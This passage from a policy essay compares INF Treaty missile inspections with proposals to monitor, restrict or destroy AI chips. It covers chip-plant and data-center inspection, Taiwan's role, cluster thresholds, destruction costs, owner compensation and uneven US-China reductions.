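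Counting the working dies is harder, because some always fail. Suppose a plant processes 10,000 wafers, or 600,000 dies, and 80 percent of them work. If the owner reports that only 75 percent work, it can divert 30,000 good processors and record them as scrap. To catch this, inspectors would need to see either the test results or the crushing of every rejected die. Even a faulty die can be useful. Nvidia sells the H100 with about one-twelfth of its processing units switched off, partly so that it can use dies with small defects.

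Two or three companies dominate production of **high-bandwidth memory**, and most of it goes into AI chips, so inspectors would find few innocent products to confuse it with. The stacks are even easier to smuggle than processors, but inspectors could use them to check the processor count. Each H100 needs five, so someone who diverted 30,000 processors would also have to divert 150,000 memory stacks, usually from a different company in a different country. If inspectors compared the two sets of records, a false scrap report at the wafer plant would not be enough to hide the diversion.

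**Packaging** joins the die and memory into a product that can work as an AI chip for the first time. A packaging plant is the closest equivalent to Votkinsk, another final assembly plant. It is the best place to start a register because inspectors could watch the final test, read the number stored in each chip and record it, as inspectors at Votkinsk recorded the identifiers on SS-25s. A stolen die would be of little use to a country without its own packaging plant outside the agreement.

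**Server assembly.** Size and weight become useful to inspectors again at this stage, because a server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms and is too big for a person to conceal. But the chips arrive loose, and server factories are more numerous and scattered than the plants that supply them. If every chip already had a registered number, inspectors could compare the numbers that entered an assembly plant with those that left in finished servers. Any missing chip would have to be accounted for in the building or in the scrap.

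### Tracking chips from fabrication to installation

Under Article VI of MIRI's draft agreement, the Coalition Technical Body would coordinate monitoring of chips from fabrication until they were in a declared cluster, rather than relying on factory gates. This would cover fabrication of the processor and memory, testing, packaging, assembly, sale and delivery. Monitoring sale and delivery matters as much as monitoring the factories, because the chips that smugglers took into China in 2024 had generally left their factories as legal products, and their owners diverted them afterward.

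If inspectors could not track a plant's output, the plant would have to stop making AI chips until they could. This rule is stricter than the INF Treaty's. In March 1990 the Soviets kept shipping missiles while the two governments argued about the X-ray machine, and under a rule like Article VI they would have had to stop. Nine days of delay cost Votkinsk $27,000 in fines, whereas a plant making 10,000 chips a day would lose or postpone about $2.2 billion in sales in a week at the H100's 2025 price. Its government would have a strong reason to declare inadequate monitoring good enough, and its rival could exaggerate small faults to keep the plant shut.

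The draft treats factories as more dangerous than chips, because a chip lasts only a few years while a factory can keep making new ones. Members could normally sell chips to one another, but to sell one another chipmaking machines they would need the consent of every member of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China. Countries outside the agreement normally could not buy chips or the machines. The Council could also cap the number of AI chips made each year, to keep any country from building up a large surplus or the capacity to make one.

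Scher and colleagues are optimistic that this would work because the industry is so concentrated. They estimated in 2025 that TSMC made around 90 percent of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and that only two or three plants could run the process used to make most of them. These numbers will change as designers move to newer processes. The draft also acknowledges that China's own supply chain is growing. It leaves the methods of monitoring and destruction to an unwritten annex.

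Governments that had decided to destroy their AI chips might prefer to ban new ones. Inspectors would then have no AI chips to track from the plant, but if plants stayed open to make phone chips, someone would still have to check that no AI chips were among them. Scher and colleagues also conclude that a ban would need monitoring unless the plants closed. In that respect, nearly every advanced chip plant resembles Votkinsk, where permitted production continued, rather than Magna, where the Americans had stopped making anything similar.

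### Trade secrets inside the plants

The INF Treaty protected factory secrets by keeping inspectors out. This would not be enough for chips, because inspectors would have to know how many dies had passed their tests. The share that pass, called the yield, is one of a chipmaker's most valuable secrets. It shows how well the company has mastered a production process and how much each chip costs to make. TSMC also holds the designs of customers that compete with one another.

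A Chinese inspector at TSMC might learn something useful to SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors. An American inspector at SMIC might learn where its production is weakest, which would help Washington decide what equipment to keep out of China.

The CargoScan settlement suggests one way to limit the damage. Inspectors could agree on the few numbers they needed and use instruments that recorded nothing else. For example, a machine at the end of the packaging line could read each chip's number and add it to a shared register, without showing inspectors the tests. Experts from both countries would have to examine the machine to confirm that it counted correctly and kept no other data. The Soviets took months to accept an X-ray machine that measured one missile stage, so negotiators should allow much longer for a system that counts millions of chips.

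Seals and cameras could reduce the number of inspectors needed inside a chip plant. Scher and colleagues quote figures showing that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals in use. The IAEA also advises companies on how to design nuclear plants that are easier to inspect. A new chip plant could have a separate sealed route from the test area to the loading dock. In an older plant, where AI chips and phone chips share machines, the owner might have to rearrange the production line.

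Hercules is an encouraging example for private industry because it kept its plant running while Soviet officers were stationed at the gate. But it was a defense contractor whose main customer had signed the treaty, and the officers stayed outside the plant. TSMC would admit foreign inspectors to its test areas to verify an agreement between two other countries.

### Taiwan

Both INF portals were in countries that had signed the treaty. The most important chip plants are in Taiwan, which governs itself but which China claims. The United States has no formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan. A treaty between Washington and Beijing could not by itself give inspectors the right to enter those plants.

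Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has said that it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the IAEA and the United States. Scher and colleagues point to these nuclear inspections as a model and suggest that Taiwan could make a similar declaration about AI chips and open its chip plants to inspection.

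This would solve the problem of Taiwan's legal status better than the problem of who would do the inspecting. China would be very unlikely to accept an American assurance about the factories that supply Nvidia, and would want its own citizens on the inspection teams. Taiwan's government would probably refuse to let Chinese officials into its most valuable plants. Both governments might accept inspectors from other countries, but each would then have to trust an outsider's count. The INF negotiators avoided this by having each side send its own inspectors.

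The draft would also give China power over Taiwan's main industry. If Taiwan counted as a member, China could use its seat on the Executive Council to block sales of new chipmaking machines to TSMC. If Taiwan counted as an outsider, the draft would normally forbid such sales. Taiwan's leaders would have good reason to reject either arrangement unless the agreement made an exception, such as automatic approval for replacement machines.

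It is unclear what a fair exchange of posts would look like. TSMC began making Nvidia processors in Arizona in 2025, so Chinese inspectors could watch a plant there in return for American inspectors at an SMIC plant. That would resemble the pairing of Magna with Votkinsk, and might help both governments win domestic support for the deal. But it would leave out the Taiwanese plants that make most AI chips. Covering those plants would require Taiwan to accept inspectors without getting posts in return, and South Korea, which makes most of the high-bandwidth memory, might have to do the same.

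### Watching data-center exits

Monitoring a gate is more useful at the data center, where the chips end up, than at the factory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and install security cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips stay where they are. Scher and Thiergart say that governments could do this immediately, without new technology, if owners let the inspectors in.

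Exits would be easier to monitor at a data center than at a factory, mainly because a data center has few reasons to send chips out. A factory ships its product every day, so inspectors have to separate permitted shipments from forbidden ones. A data center could be required to get approval before any AI chip leaves. Inspectors could then treat any unapproved chip at the exit as a violation, without knowing how the owner makes its money or how the manufacturer made the chip.

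Most of the inspectors' work would come from repairs. Colossus 2 has roughly 440,000 chips. If its owner replaced 5 percent of them a year, about 60 would leave every day. Inspectors could check the serial numbers of these chips against the register and seal the chips in a container for the shredder. Because chips are small enough to hide, inspectors would also have to search the technicians, as they would at a chip factory, but a data center has far fewer staff.

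Inspectors could monitor a site's power use, heat and network traffic from outside the fence. This would reveal the removal of many chips but not of a few. Removing 100,000 chips from Colossus 2 would cut its chips' power use by nearly a quarter, though the owner could install heaters to disguise the drop. Removing 440 would cut it by a tenth of a percent. Inspectors would need regular counts by serial number to catch losses that small.

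Data can also leave a building over the network, where guards at the door would not notice it. A one-terabyte trained model would take 80 seconds to send at 100 gigabits per second. Scher and Thiergart suggest strong security to keep models from leaving monitored data centers, which would mean controlling the network as well as the doors. Guards could also confirm that every chip is still inside without knowing what the chips are computing. Scher and colleagues say that inspectors would probably need access to the building, devices on the chips, or both to rule out forbidden training.

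None of that matters much for an agreement to destroy chips, because data center exits would need guards only from the day an owner declared its chips until the day it shredded them. Without guards, an owner could replace good chips with broken ones while waiting its turn. Stationing 30 inspectors, as at Votkinsk, at each of the 86 large data centers in Epoch AI's survey would take about 2,600 people, though smaller teams with cameras might be enough.

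### Which parts of the portal carry over

The INF portal did several jobs at once, and they do not all transfer to chips equally well.

| What inspectors did at the INF portal | Could they do it at a chip plant's gate? | What they would need inside |
|---|---|---|
| Watched a few exits and the perimeter | Yes, but they would also have to search people and parcels | Nothing |
| Let small, light vehicles go | No, except for finished servers | Seals on every container of chips |
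| Told a banned missile from a permitted one | Partly, if they could open or X-ray packages | Samples from the production line |
| Counted the missiles that left | Only those the owner declared | Test results and control of scrap |
| Recorded an identifier on each missile, under START I | Yes, once the chips had numbers | A post at the final test |

Inspectors would mainly need to see the test area, the scrap bins and the end of the packaging line, so the machines that print the circuits could stay out of sight. Such inspections would still require much more access than either superpower gave in 1988.

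The INF portals also left a gap that chip monitors might be able to fill. Each country watched only one of the other's factories, so inspectors at Votkinsk could not have detected a secret SS-20 plant elsewhere. A secret plant for the most advanced chips would need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits and which only ASML makes. Each is about the size of a bus and weighs more than 150 tonnes, so inspectors could use size and weight to detect them, as they did with missiles. They could record each machine as it left the factory in the Netherlands and check regularly that it was still where its owner had installed it. Tracking these machines would not reveal every secret AI chip plant, because SMIC makes Huawei's AI chips with older machines, which are far more numerous and already in China.

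## Weapons with one use and chips with many

Even perfect inspection of chip plants and data centers would not settle whether governments should destroy the chips. An INF missile belonged to a state, earned no money and had no civilian use. An AI chip usually belongs to a company, which might use it in a single day to answer a student's question, rank advertisements, screen drug molecules and help train a new model. Critics of the missile comparison therefore object that an AI agreement would destroy part of the economy, whereas the weapons the superpowers gave up were surplus.

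Some parts of the missile systems had other uses, and the treaty let their owners keep them. The Soviet Union, for example, planned to turn its launch trucks into cranes. A chip agreement could not make the same exception, because the circuits that answer a student's question also train new models.

### Drawing the line

The INF Treaty identified the missiles it banned by ground launch and range. Negotiators argued about the range of the SS-23, but nobody doubted that it was a missile. The category of AI chips is less clear, and Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates them from other advanced chips. Their draft describes AI chips as circuits designed mainly for AI, along with other hardware that owners could effectively repurpose, and leaves the precise definition to an annex.

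The draft therefore relies on the total computing capacity of a group of chips. It uses total processing performance (TPP), a measure from American export rules that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. Sixteen H100s have a TPP of 253,184, and any group in one place with a higher TPP counts as a covered cluster. A group also counts if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

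Export officials have used such thresholds for years. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, judge that the American definition of October 2023 covered the right chips, because buyers then turned from legal workarounds to smuggling. Smugglers broke the rule on a large scale, though its meaning was clear. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025.

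The US government is preparing a rule for foreign data centers that Chinese companies might use remotely. UA.News' *US prepares AI chip licensing for foreign data centers*, which relays a TechCrunch report, puts the threshold at a TPP of 12 million, or about 750 H100s, which is 47 times MIRI's limit. The rule would exempt commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose what a shopper sees. That exemption makes sense for a license, because officials can revoke it if the customer starts using the chips for something else. An agreement to destroy chips could not safely exempt them based on their current use, because the owner could change that use the next day.

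### Gaming cards, a supercomputer and a hospital

MIRI's draft uses the 16-chip limit to decide which clusters to monitor. If a destruction agreement used the same limit to decide which clusters to scrap, several ordinary owners would lose theirs.

Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, has about a third of the capacity of an H100 as measured by TPP. One player's computer is far below the limit, but 48 of these cards together exceed it, so a large internet café could count as a covered cluster. Read literally, the definition would even cover an office with about a thousand recent smartphones, because it includes the small AI processors in the phones.

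Aarne and Petrie think governments could probably exempt consumer graphics cards. Large companies rarely build data centers with them, and anyone who bought enough to matter would be conspicuous. Recalling the cards already in people's homes would also be impractical. The exemption is fairly safe while millions of data center chips remain in service. It would be riskier after governments had destroyed those chips, because a million RTX 4090s have about as much raw capacity as 330,000 H100s. Slow home internet connections would still make the consumer cards hard to combine for training.

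Scher and colleagues list "every supercomputer" as a covered cluster, which would include those at weather centers. Some weather centers use the same chips as AI companies. A center with 1,000 H100s running at half their full 16-bit speed could reach MIRI's training limit of 10²⁴ operations in 23 days. Others use ordinary processors, which are much slower at AI work, but a large machine with 10,000 of them would have six times the permitted capacity if each performed 10 trillion 16-bit operations a second.

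Weather forecasters could keep using their supercomputers under monitoring. Weather models mostly use higher-precision numbers than AI models do, and MIRI's draft would let inspectors restrict the number formats a machine can use. Under a destruction rule, governments would have to scrap these supercomputers or exempt them, and an exempt one full of H100s would be an obvious place to train a forbidden model.

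Suppose a hospital uses two servers with eight H100s each to read scans and draft notes. Its 16 chips are within the limit, but a third server would put it over. Sixteen H200s would also exceed the limit. They calculate no faster than H100s, but each has 141 gigabytes of memory, so only nine fit under the memory limit.

Scher and colleagues suggest moving small clusters like this to a larger data center and letting the owner use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The hospital would then depend on a network connection and have to send patient data outside the building. It could probably accept these drawbacks, whereas shredding the chips would end the service.

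A rule based on capacity is therefore much better suited to inspection than to destruction, because if the rule covers the wrong machine, the only harm from inspecting it is an unnecessary visit.

### What destruction would cost

The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate for Colossus 2 is $35.8 billion for 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or about $32,500 each, including the building and its power supply. If two-thirds of that paid for servers and networking, replacing the hardware would cost about $22,000 per H100-equivalent.

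Rent gives a rough measure of the lost service. If an H100-equivalent rents for $2 an hour and has a customer 70 percent of the time, it earns about $12,300 a year.

| Share of world capacity destroyed | H100-equivalents | Cost to replace the hardware | Rent lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 million | $44 billion | $25 billion |
| 50% | 10 million | $220 billion | $123 billion |
| 90% | 18 million | $396 billion | $221 billion |

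Adding the last two columns together would double-count, because buyers pay for a chip expecting to earn that rent. The figures probably overstate what owners would lose, since used chips are worth less than new ones and a shortage would raise the rent on the remaining chips. But they leave out every chip installed in 2026 and the losses of users, many of whom get more from these services than they pay for them. The two-thirds share, the rent and the 70 percent are assumptions, so the table shows only the rough scale of the cost.

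The INF missiles cost much less in total than the world's AI hardware. At $20 million each in today's money, a deliberately high figure meant to include a share of the launchers and development, the 846 American missiles would have cost $17 billion, less than half the price of Colossus 2. All 2,692 missiles would have cost $54 billion, about an eighth of what it would cost to replace the world's AI hardware. Scrapping the missiles also saved their owners the cost of crews to guard and maintain them. Scrapping a data center saves some electricity, but only about $1,000 worth a year for each H100.

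### Paying private owners

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment lets the US government take private property for public use if it pays "just compensation". Scher and colleagues suggest that the government could use this power to consolidate chips. The same power could support destroying them.

Courts normally set compensation at the property's market value at the time the government takes it. The five largest American owners held about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the government took half of them and they were worth half the price of new hardware, it would owe about $77 billion, less than a tenth of annual US military spending.

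Governments would know whom to pay for most chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. But companies that rent their chips, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, would also lose out, and they might receive little or nothing. In 1923 the Supreme Court ruled against a company that had lost a valuable steel contract when the government requisitioned the steelmaker's output, because the government had taken the steel and not the contract.

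The US government might also argue that it owes owners no compensation, because a ban on dangerous property is different from a taking. In 1887 the Supreme Court let Kansas ban brewing without paying a brewer whose buildings had lost most of their value. In 2018 the federal government ordered owners of bump stocks, devices that make a rifle fire faster, to destroy them or hand them in. Federal courts rejected claims for compensation, though the Supreme Court later struck down the order for another reason. It is uncertain whether judges would treat a legally purchased data center the same way. Paying would be wiser in any case, because owners who expect a fair price have more reason to declare their chips than to hide them.

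The United States has already bound private companies to an arms control treaty. After the country ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed an act in 1998 to implement it, and the Commerce Department wrote rules for the chemical industry. Companies must report their work with certain chemicals and accept international inspectors. If an owner refuses entry, officials need a warrant. The act also lets owners sue the government if an inspection amounts to a taking of their property.

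The Chemical Weapons Convention is a good precedent for monitoring private data centers but a weaker one for destroying the chips in them. The chemical weapons that the United States burned belonged to its army, while private companies mostly had to file declarations and admit inspectors.

### Compulsion in China

China's constitution also lets the state take private property in the public interest and provides for compensation, but owners are much less likely to stop the government in court. Some data centers belong to state-owned telecom companies, which Beijing can order to comply. Others belong to private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, which depend on the government's goodwill.

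Beijing's 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining suggests that a government order might close large sites within weeks but miss some operators who carry on. Miners run warehouses full of specialized chips that compete to earn new coins. Researchers at the University of Cambridge estimated that China's share of the world's bitcoin mining fell from 46 percent in April 2021 to zero in July. By September it was back above 20 percent, apparently because some miners had resumed in secret. Beijing had not destroyed the chips, and other miners had shipped their machines abroad.

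An AI agreement would also have to guard against a government that did not want to find undeclared chips. Aarne and Petrie warn that governments may be able to make companies falsify their records. Beijing's power to make a company scrap its chips also makes it easier to force the company to lie about them. An American chip owner under such pressure might sue, complain to Congress or talk to a newspaper, and Chinese officials could read about it. American officials would have fewer such sources in China.

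### Scrapping only the largest clusters

Governments could answer the cost objection by scrapping only the clusters best able to train a frontier model, paying the owners, and leaving hospitals and weather centers alone. Replacing the hardware at Colossus 2 would cost about $24 billion, compared with $220 billion for half of the world's capacity.

A chip in a large cluster is no more dangerous than the same chip in a small one. Colossus 2 is suitable for a huge training run because it has many chips connected by fast links. If governments shredded its chips but set no limit on other sites, the owner could assemble another large cluster from chips elsewhere. If they limited the size of every cluster, the owner could comply by spreading Colossus 2's chips over many small sites instead of shredding them. The INF Treaty did not have this problem, because two SS-20s at different bases were as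 dangerous as two at the same base.

Scrapping the largest clusters would still reduce the world's total stock of chips, leave fewer for someone to reassemble later, and visibly show commitment. Those benefits would have to justify the cost, because a limit on cluster size would provide much of the protection by itself.

### Diluted uranium and converted chemical plants

A second reply is that, under other agreements, states have converted dual-use material to peaceful purposes instead of destroying it. In 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from Russian nuclear weapons, enough for about 20,000 warheads. Weapons uranium is typically about 90 percent uranium-235, the form that sustains a nuclear explosion. Russian plants diluted it with less enriched uranium to below 5 percent uranium-235, which is suitable for power stations but not for bombs. This produced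 more than 14,000 tonnes of reactor fuel. The last shipment reached the United States in 2013, after the fuel had supplied about a tenth of American electricity for two decades.

Dilution alone was reversible, because a country with enrichment plants could have enriched the uranium again with less work than starting from natural uranium. But the fuel went to another country, where reactors consumed it.

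The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly let countries destroy their chemical weapons factories or convert them to peaceful purposes. According to the United Nations, 14 countries declared 97 plants and had destroyed or converted all of them by the end of 2018. NACWC, India's national authority for the convention, counts 74 destroyed and 23 converted, with seven of the converted plants still under international monitoring. Owners of converted plants could keep ordinary buildings and equipment but had to destroy equipment specially designed for making weapons.

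Converting an emptied data center to ordinary computing would follow the chemical weapons example. It might save a third of the cost of a site like Colossus 2, but the chips would still be lost.

### Whether a chip can be converted

The equivalent of diluted uranium would be a chip that could run existing models but never again help train a new one. Engineers cannot make such a chip by removing the circuits used for training, because the same circuits are needed to run models.

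They could restrict the chip in three other ways:

- **Slow cables.** Owners could connect their servers with slow links, which hinder training much more than inference. A technician with faster cables could undo the change in days.
- **A digital lock.** The chip could refuse to train unless it received a coded permission. Aarne and Petrie describe a small security processor that would enforce such rules inside a tamper-resistant case, and they hope that owners could retrofit some existing chips with it. The lock would last only as long as nobody found a way around it, and a government with physical possession of the chips could spend years looking for one.
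- **Permanent damage to the fast links.** Engineers could disable the connections on the chip itself, which would be hard to repair. But a model with a trillion parameters needs at least 13 H100s just to hold it at one byte per parameter, so this would also prevent the chips from running large models efficiently.

The first two methods preserve useful work but are reversible, while the third is more permanent but prevents much of that work. Uranium avoided this trade-off because civilian use destroyed the material, but a chip used to answer a billion questions can still train a model afterward.

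A lock on training would also leave inference unrestricted, and a capable model could do forbidden AI research during inference. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers screening all user prompts and model responses for signs of such research. Because inference needs relatively few chips, screening would give high confidence only if inspectors covered virtually all of the relevant clusters.

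### The case for monitored use

Chips that cannot be permanently converted might still be safe under continuous supervision. Scher and colleagues compare this to the IAEA's inspections, which let countries without nuclear weapons run reactors. Allowing supervised use gives governments a reason to join an agreement, since members could keep using their chips while outsiders would have trouble buying any. Chips could also stay in private hands under government inspection. The United States already stations two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses cannot operate without a government inspector present.

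Monitored use also has a fallback, since MIRI's draft would require owners to switch off any chips whose activity inspectors could not determine. Koopmanschap and Barten think a shutdown would be enough to control declared chips, because an operator can cut the power to a whole site from one point. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, as dangerous training comes to need less hardware, and destruction would depend on the same search.

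This argument for monitoring is strong, but it holds only while owners let the inspectors stay. Monitoring may also cost more than the argument implies, because the chips earn money only while inspectors can verify their work. If the verification tools are not ready, the chips have to be shut down.

### Verification tools in late 2026

Methods that rely on people are the closest to ready. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think governments could set up whistleblower programs and staff interviews with little preparation. Their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how well they can keep a secret. Devices on or beside the chips are less ready, and Baker and colleagues expect cheaters to get around them until engineers make substantial progress.

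*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and found a similar gap. Most of those that governments could use soon were for monitoring or administrative enforcement. The ones a treaty would need most were still in research and development, including counters that record how many operations a chip has performed, proofs that a training run matched its description, and off-switches built into the hardware.

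One of the more concrete designs is for a gateway through which all data entering or leaving a data center would pass. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe how it would work:

1. The gateway calculates a short digital fingerprint of each piece of data and sends only the fingerprint to the inspectors.
2. The owner stores the original data.
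3. The inspectors later pick fingerprints at random, and the owner submits the matching data to a secure facility.
4. The facility checks that the data fit the fingerprint and the work that the owner declared, without showing the data to the inspectors.

If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false one. Optical splitters would let each side see what the other's equipment sent, so the two governments would not need to agree on a processor they both trusted.

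The gateway would make it hard to send the result of a forbidden training run out over the network. It would not stop the run itself, and guards would still have to stop anyone from carrying the result out on a drive. In June 2026 the gateway was a schematic design. Cankaya and colleagues expected that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, but that device would not yet have been tested by years of attack from a hostile intelligence agency.

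The diplomacy is at an earlier stage than the engineering. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported in November that the United States and China planned to discuss how to warn each other about AI safety problems and share methods of testing advanced systems. They had discussed an emergency notification system in September, but it was not yet operating. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published later that month, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) were still exploring what kinds of verification the two countries could attempt together.

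In 2025, Scher and colleagues, drawing on an earlier estimate, thought secure mechanisms built into chips would take another two to five years to develop. They hoped that adding such mechanisms to existing chips would take one or two years if inspectors were already tracking the chips. Governments that wanted an agreement sooner could switch off the chips they could not verify and restart them when the tools were ready. While the chips were off, their owners would lose as much rental income as if they had shredded them. After five years, most of the spared hardware would be obsolete.

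## Unequal cuts between rivals

If most of the world's AI chips were scrapped, American owners would lose several times as much as Chinese owners. The Soviet Union accepted a similarly unequal deal in 1987, when it agreed to destroy 1,000 more missiles than the United States. Its reasons for agreeing help show whether the United States might accept unequal cuts to AI chips.

### From the dual-track decision to zero

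In October 1977 the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, warned in a London speech that the new SS-20s threatened Western Europe. The superpowers had by then accepted rough equality in intercontinental weapons, and some Europeans doubted that an American president would risk losing Chicago to defend Hamburg. NATO made its dual-track decision two years later, partly to reassure them.

Many people thought Reagan's offer of November 1981, known as the zero option, was designed to fail. The Soviet Union would have had to scrap missiles it had already deployed, while the United States would only have had to cancel its plan to deploy new ones. Antinuclear campaigners accused Reagan of wanting a refusal so that he could deploy the new missiles and blame Moscow. Even his secretary of state, Alexander Haig, thought it absurd to expect the Soviets to agree.

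Both sides then tried compromises. In July 1982 the chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, sketched a deal during a walk in the woods near Geneva that allowed each side 75 launchers in Europe but no Pershing IIs. Both governments rejected it. In autumn 1983 the United States proposed a worldwide ceiling of 420 warheads on each side. The Soviet Union proposed "equal reductions," under which it would withdraw 572 warheads if NATO canceled its 572 missiles. That would have left the Soviet Union with several hundred warheads on such missiles and the United States with none.

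In 1987 Gorbachev agreed to eliminate more types of missile than Reagan had first asked. Reagan's 1981 offer covered only intermediate-range missiles, of which the Soviet Union eventually destroyed 212 more than the United States did. In April 1987 Gorbachev offered to give up shorter-range missiles as well. The Soviet Union had 957 of these and the United States had 169, a difference of 788. Gorbachev's offer therefore accounted for nearly four-fifths of the 1,000 extra missiles the Soviet Union destroyed.

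### Why Moscow agreed

One explanation is that NATO's deployment made Moscow accept zero. Moscow had refused zero when the American missiles were only planned, and it accepted after all 108 Pershing II launchers were in West Germany. In January 1985, two months before Gorbachev took power, it had also agreed to resume talks. But the Soviets first responded to the deployment by walking out of the talks and moving more missiles into East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and three years passed before a Soviet leader accepted anything close to zero.

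The Pershing II particularly worried Soviet generals because it could hit targets in the western Soviet Union from West Germany in roughly ten minutes and was accurate enough to threaten command bunkers. The SS-20 could not reach the mainland United States. Moscow was therefore removing a threat to its own territory and Washington a threat to its allies, so one Pershing II was worth several SS-20s in a trade. Gorbachev later compared the American missiles to a pistol held to his country's head. Yet Moscow rejected the deal that Nitze and Kvitsinsky sketched, which would have kept every Pershing II out of Europe.

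Soviet leaders may have hoped in 1982 that protesters would stop the missiles without any Soviet concessions. By 1983 five million people had signed the Krefeld Appeal, which called on the West German government to withdraw its support for the deployment. The protests did not prevent the deployment, although the Dutch government delayed for so long that no missiles reached the Netherlands. They did contribute to the proposal to eliminate the missiles on both sides, because Reagan made it partly to reassure European voters. Some NATO leaders were uneasy about losing the missiles in 1987, but they could hardly reject their own proposal.

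The last explanation is that the Soviet Union was changing. Gorbachev inherited a stagnant economy, a war in Afghanistan and a military that consumed perhaps 15 percent or more of national output. Scrapping the missiles saved little money, but he needed calmer relations with the West before he could cut the rest of the military. In February 1987 he stopped insisting that the United States first limit its missile defense program. In May a West German teenager landed a small plane beside Red Square, which gave Gorbachev an excuse to replace his defense minister. Two months later he agreed to eliminate both classes of missile worldwide. In December 1988 he announced a cut of 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return.

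A combination of the first and last explanations fits the timing best. The deployment gave Moscow something to gain from a treaty, but it took a new leader to decide that the gain justified what Moscow would have to give up.

### Why zero made the cuts acceptable

Any ceiling above zero would have required the two governments to agree on a fair balance. They would have had to decide how many single-warhead American missiles equaled an SS-20 with three warheads, whether to count missiles in Soviet Asia, and whether to include British and French forces. A ceiling of zero made these decisions unnecessary because the two countries would be equal, with no INF missiles and no right to build any.

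A limit of zero also gave each leader something to tell his public. Reagan could point out that the Soviets were destroying more than twice as many missiles. Gorbachev could say that he had removed every American missile on European soil that could strike the Soviet Union. The deal was easier to defend because neither leader had to explain why the other side was keeping some missiles.

But the two countries went to equal levels, zero, in only one class of weapon. Both could accept an unequal cut because they were keeping so many other weapons.

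### What the superpowers kept

The United States and the Soviet Union kept their intercontinental missiles, missile submarines and bombers. The American ground-launched cruise missile was a version of the Navy's Tomahawk, and the Navy kept its Tomahawks, including some with nuclear warheads. The United States reused nuclear explosives from the Pershing II in aircraft bombs. The Soviet Union kept the engineers who designed the SS-20 and the factory that assembled it.

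Later estimates put the two stockpiles at more than 60,000 warheads in 1987. If every missile on the final lists had carried its full load, the Soviet missiles would have held 3,154 warheads and the American ones 846. That is 4,000 warheads, or a little over 6 percent of the two stockpiles. The commonly quoted figure is about 4 percent, probably because it leaves out spare missiles.

### Countries outside the treaty

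The treaty did not bind Britain, France or China. France kept 18 missiles in silos in Provence until 1996. They had a range of about 3,500 kilometers, so the treaty would have banned them if France had signed. China was also free to build INF missiles, and American officials later gave this as one reason for leaving the treaty. In 1987 the superpowers could tolerate these exceptions because the three countries had only about 1,000 warheads among them.

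West Germany's 72 Pershing IAs were a harder case, because the missiles belonged to West Germany but their nuclear warheads were American. The Soviet Union wanted them in the treaty, but the United States refused to negotiate over an ally's weapons in a bilateral agreement. Chancellor Helmut Kohl resolved the dispute in August 1987 by announcing that West Germany would scrap the missiles once the superpowers had destroyed theirs.

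A similar declaration could help with data centers in countries that host American or Chinese computing but do not want to join a treaty. Malaysia, for example, could promise to close a site when the company using it had to scrap its chips at home. This would work only for a few cooperative hosts, and Kohl's declaration covered just 72 missiles, while far more AI hardware is outside the United States and China.

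### How much each country has

Estimates of the American and Chinese shares of the world's AI computing capacity differ because some count it by owner and others by location. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records to measure location, estimates that since 2022, 72 percent of this capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China made itself.

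Smuggling explains part of the difference. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the capacity there, but the number could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's access still higher, at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or 14 percent of a world total of 20 million. Chinese companies rent over a third of that capacity abroad. Without the rented capacity, the estimate falls to about 1.8 million, or 9 percent, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate by location. A second ChinaTalk analysis, based on how much computing China's AI models need, also gave about 2.8 million, but ChinaTalk gives a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

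The table below uses the location shares, which are the most relevant to inspectors. Out of 20 million H100-equivalents, these shares put 14.4 million in the United States and 2 million in China. The costs assume a replacement price of $22,000 per H100-equivalent.

| Rule | United States destroys | China destroys | What remains (US / China) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each destroys 1 million | 1 million ($22 billion) | 1 million ($22 billion) | 13.4 million / 1 million |
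| Each destroys 50% | 7.2 million ($158 billion) | 1 million ($22 billion) | 7.2 million / 1 million |
| Each destroys 90% | 13 million ($285 billion) | 1.8 million ($40 billion) | 1.4 million / 0.2 million |
| Each may keep 2 million | 12.4 million ($273 billion) | None | 2 million / 2 million |
| Each may keep 1 million | 13.4 million ($295 billion) | 1 million ($22 billion) | 1 million / 1 million |
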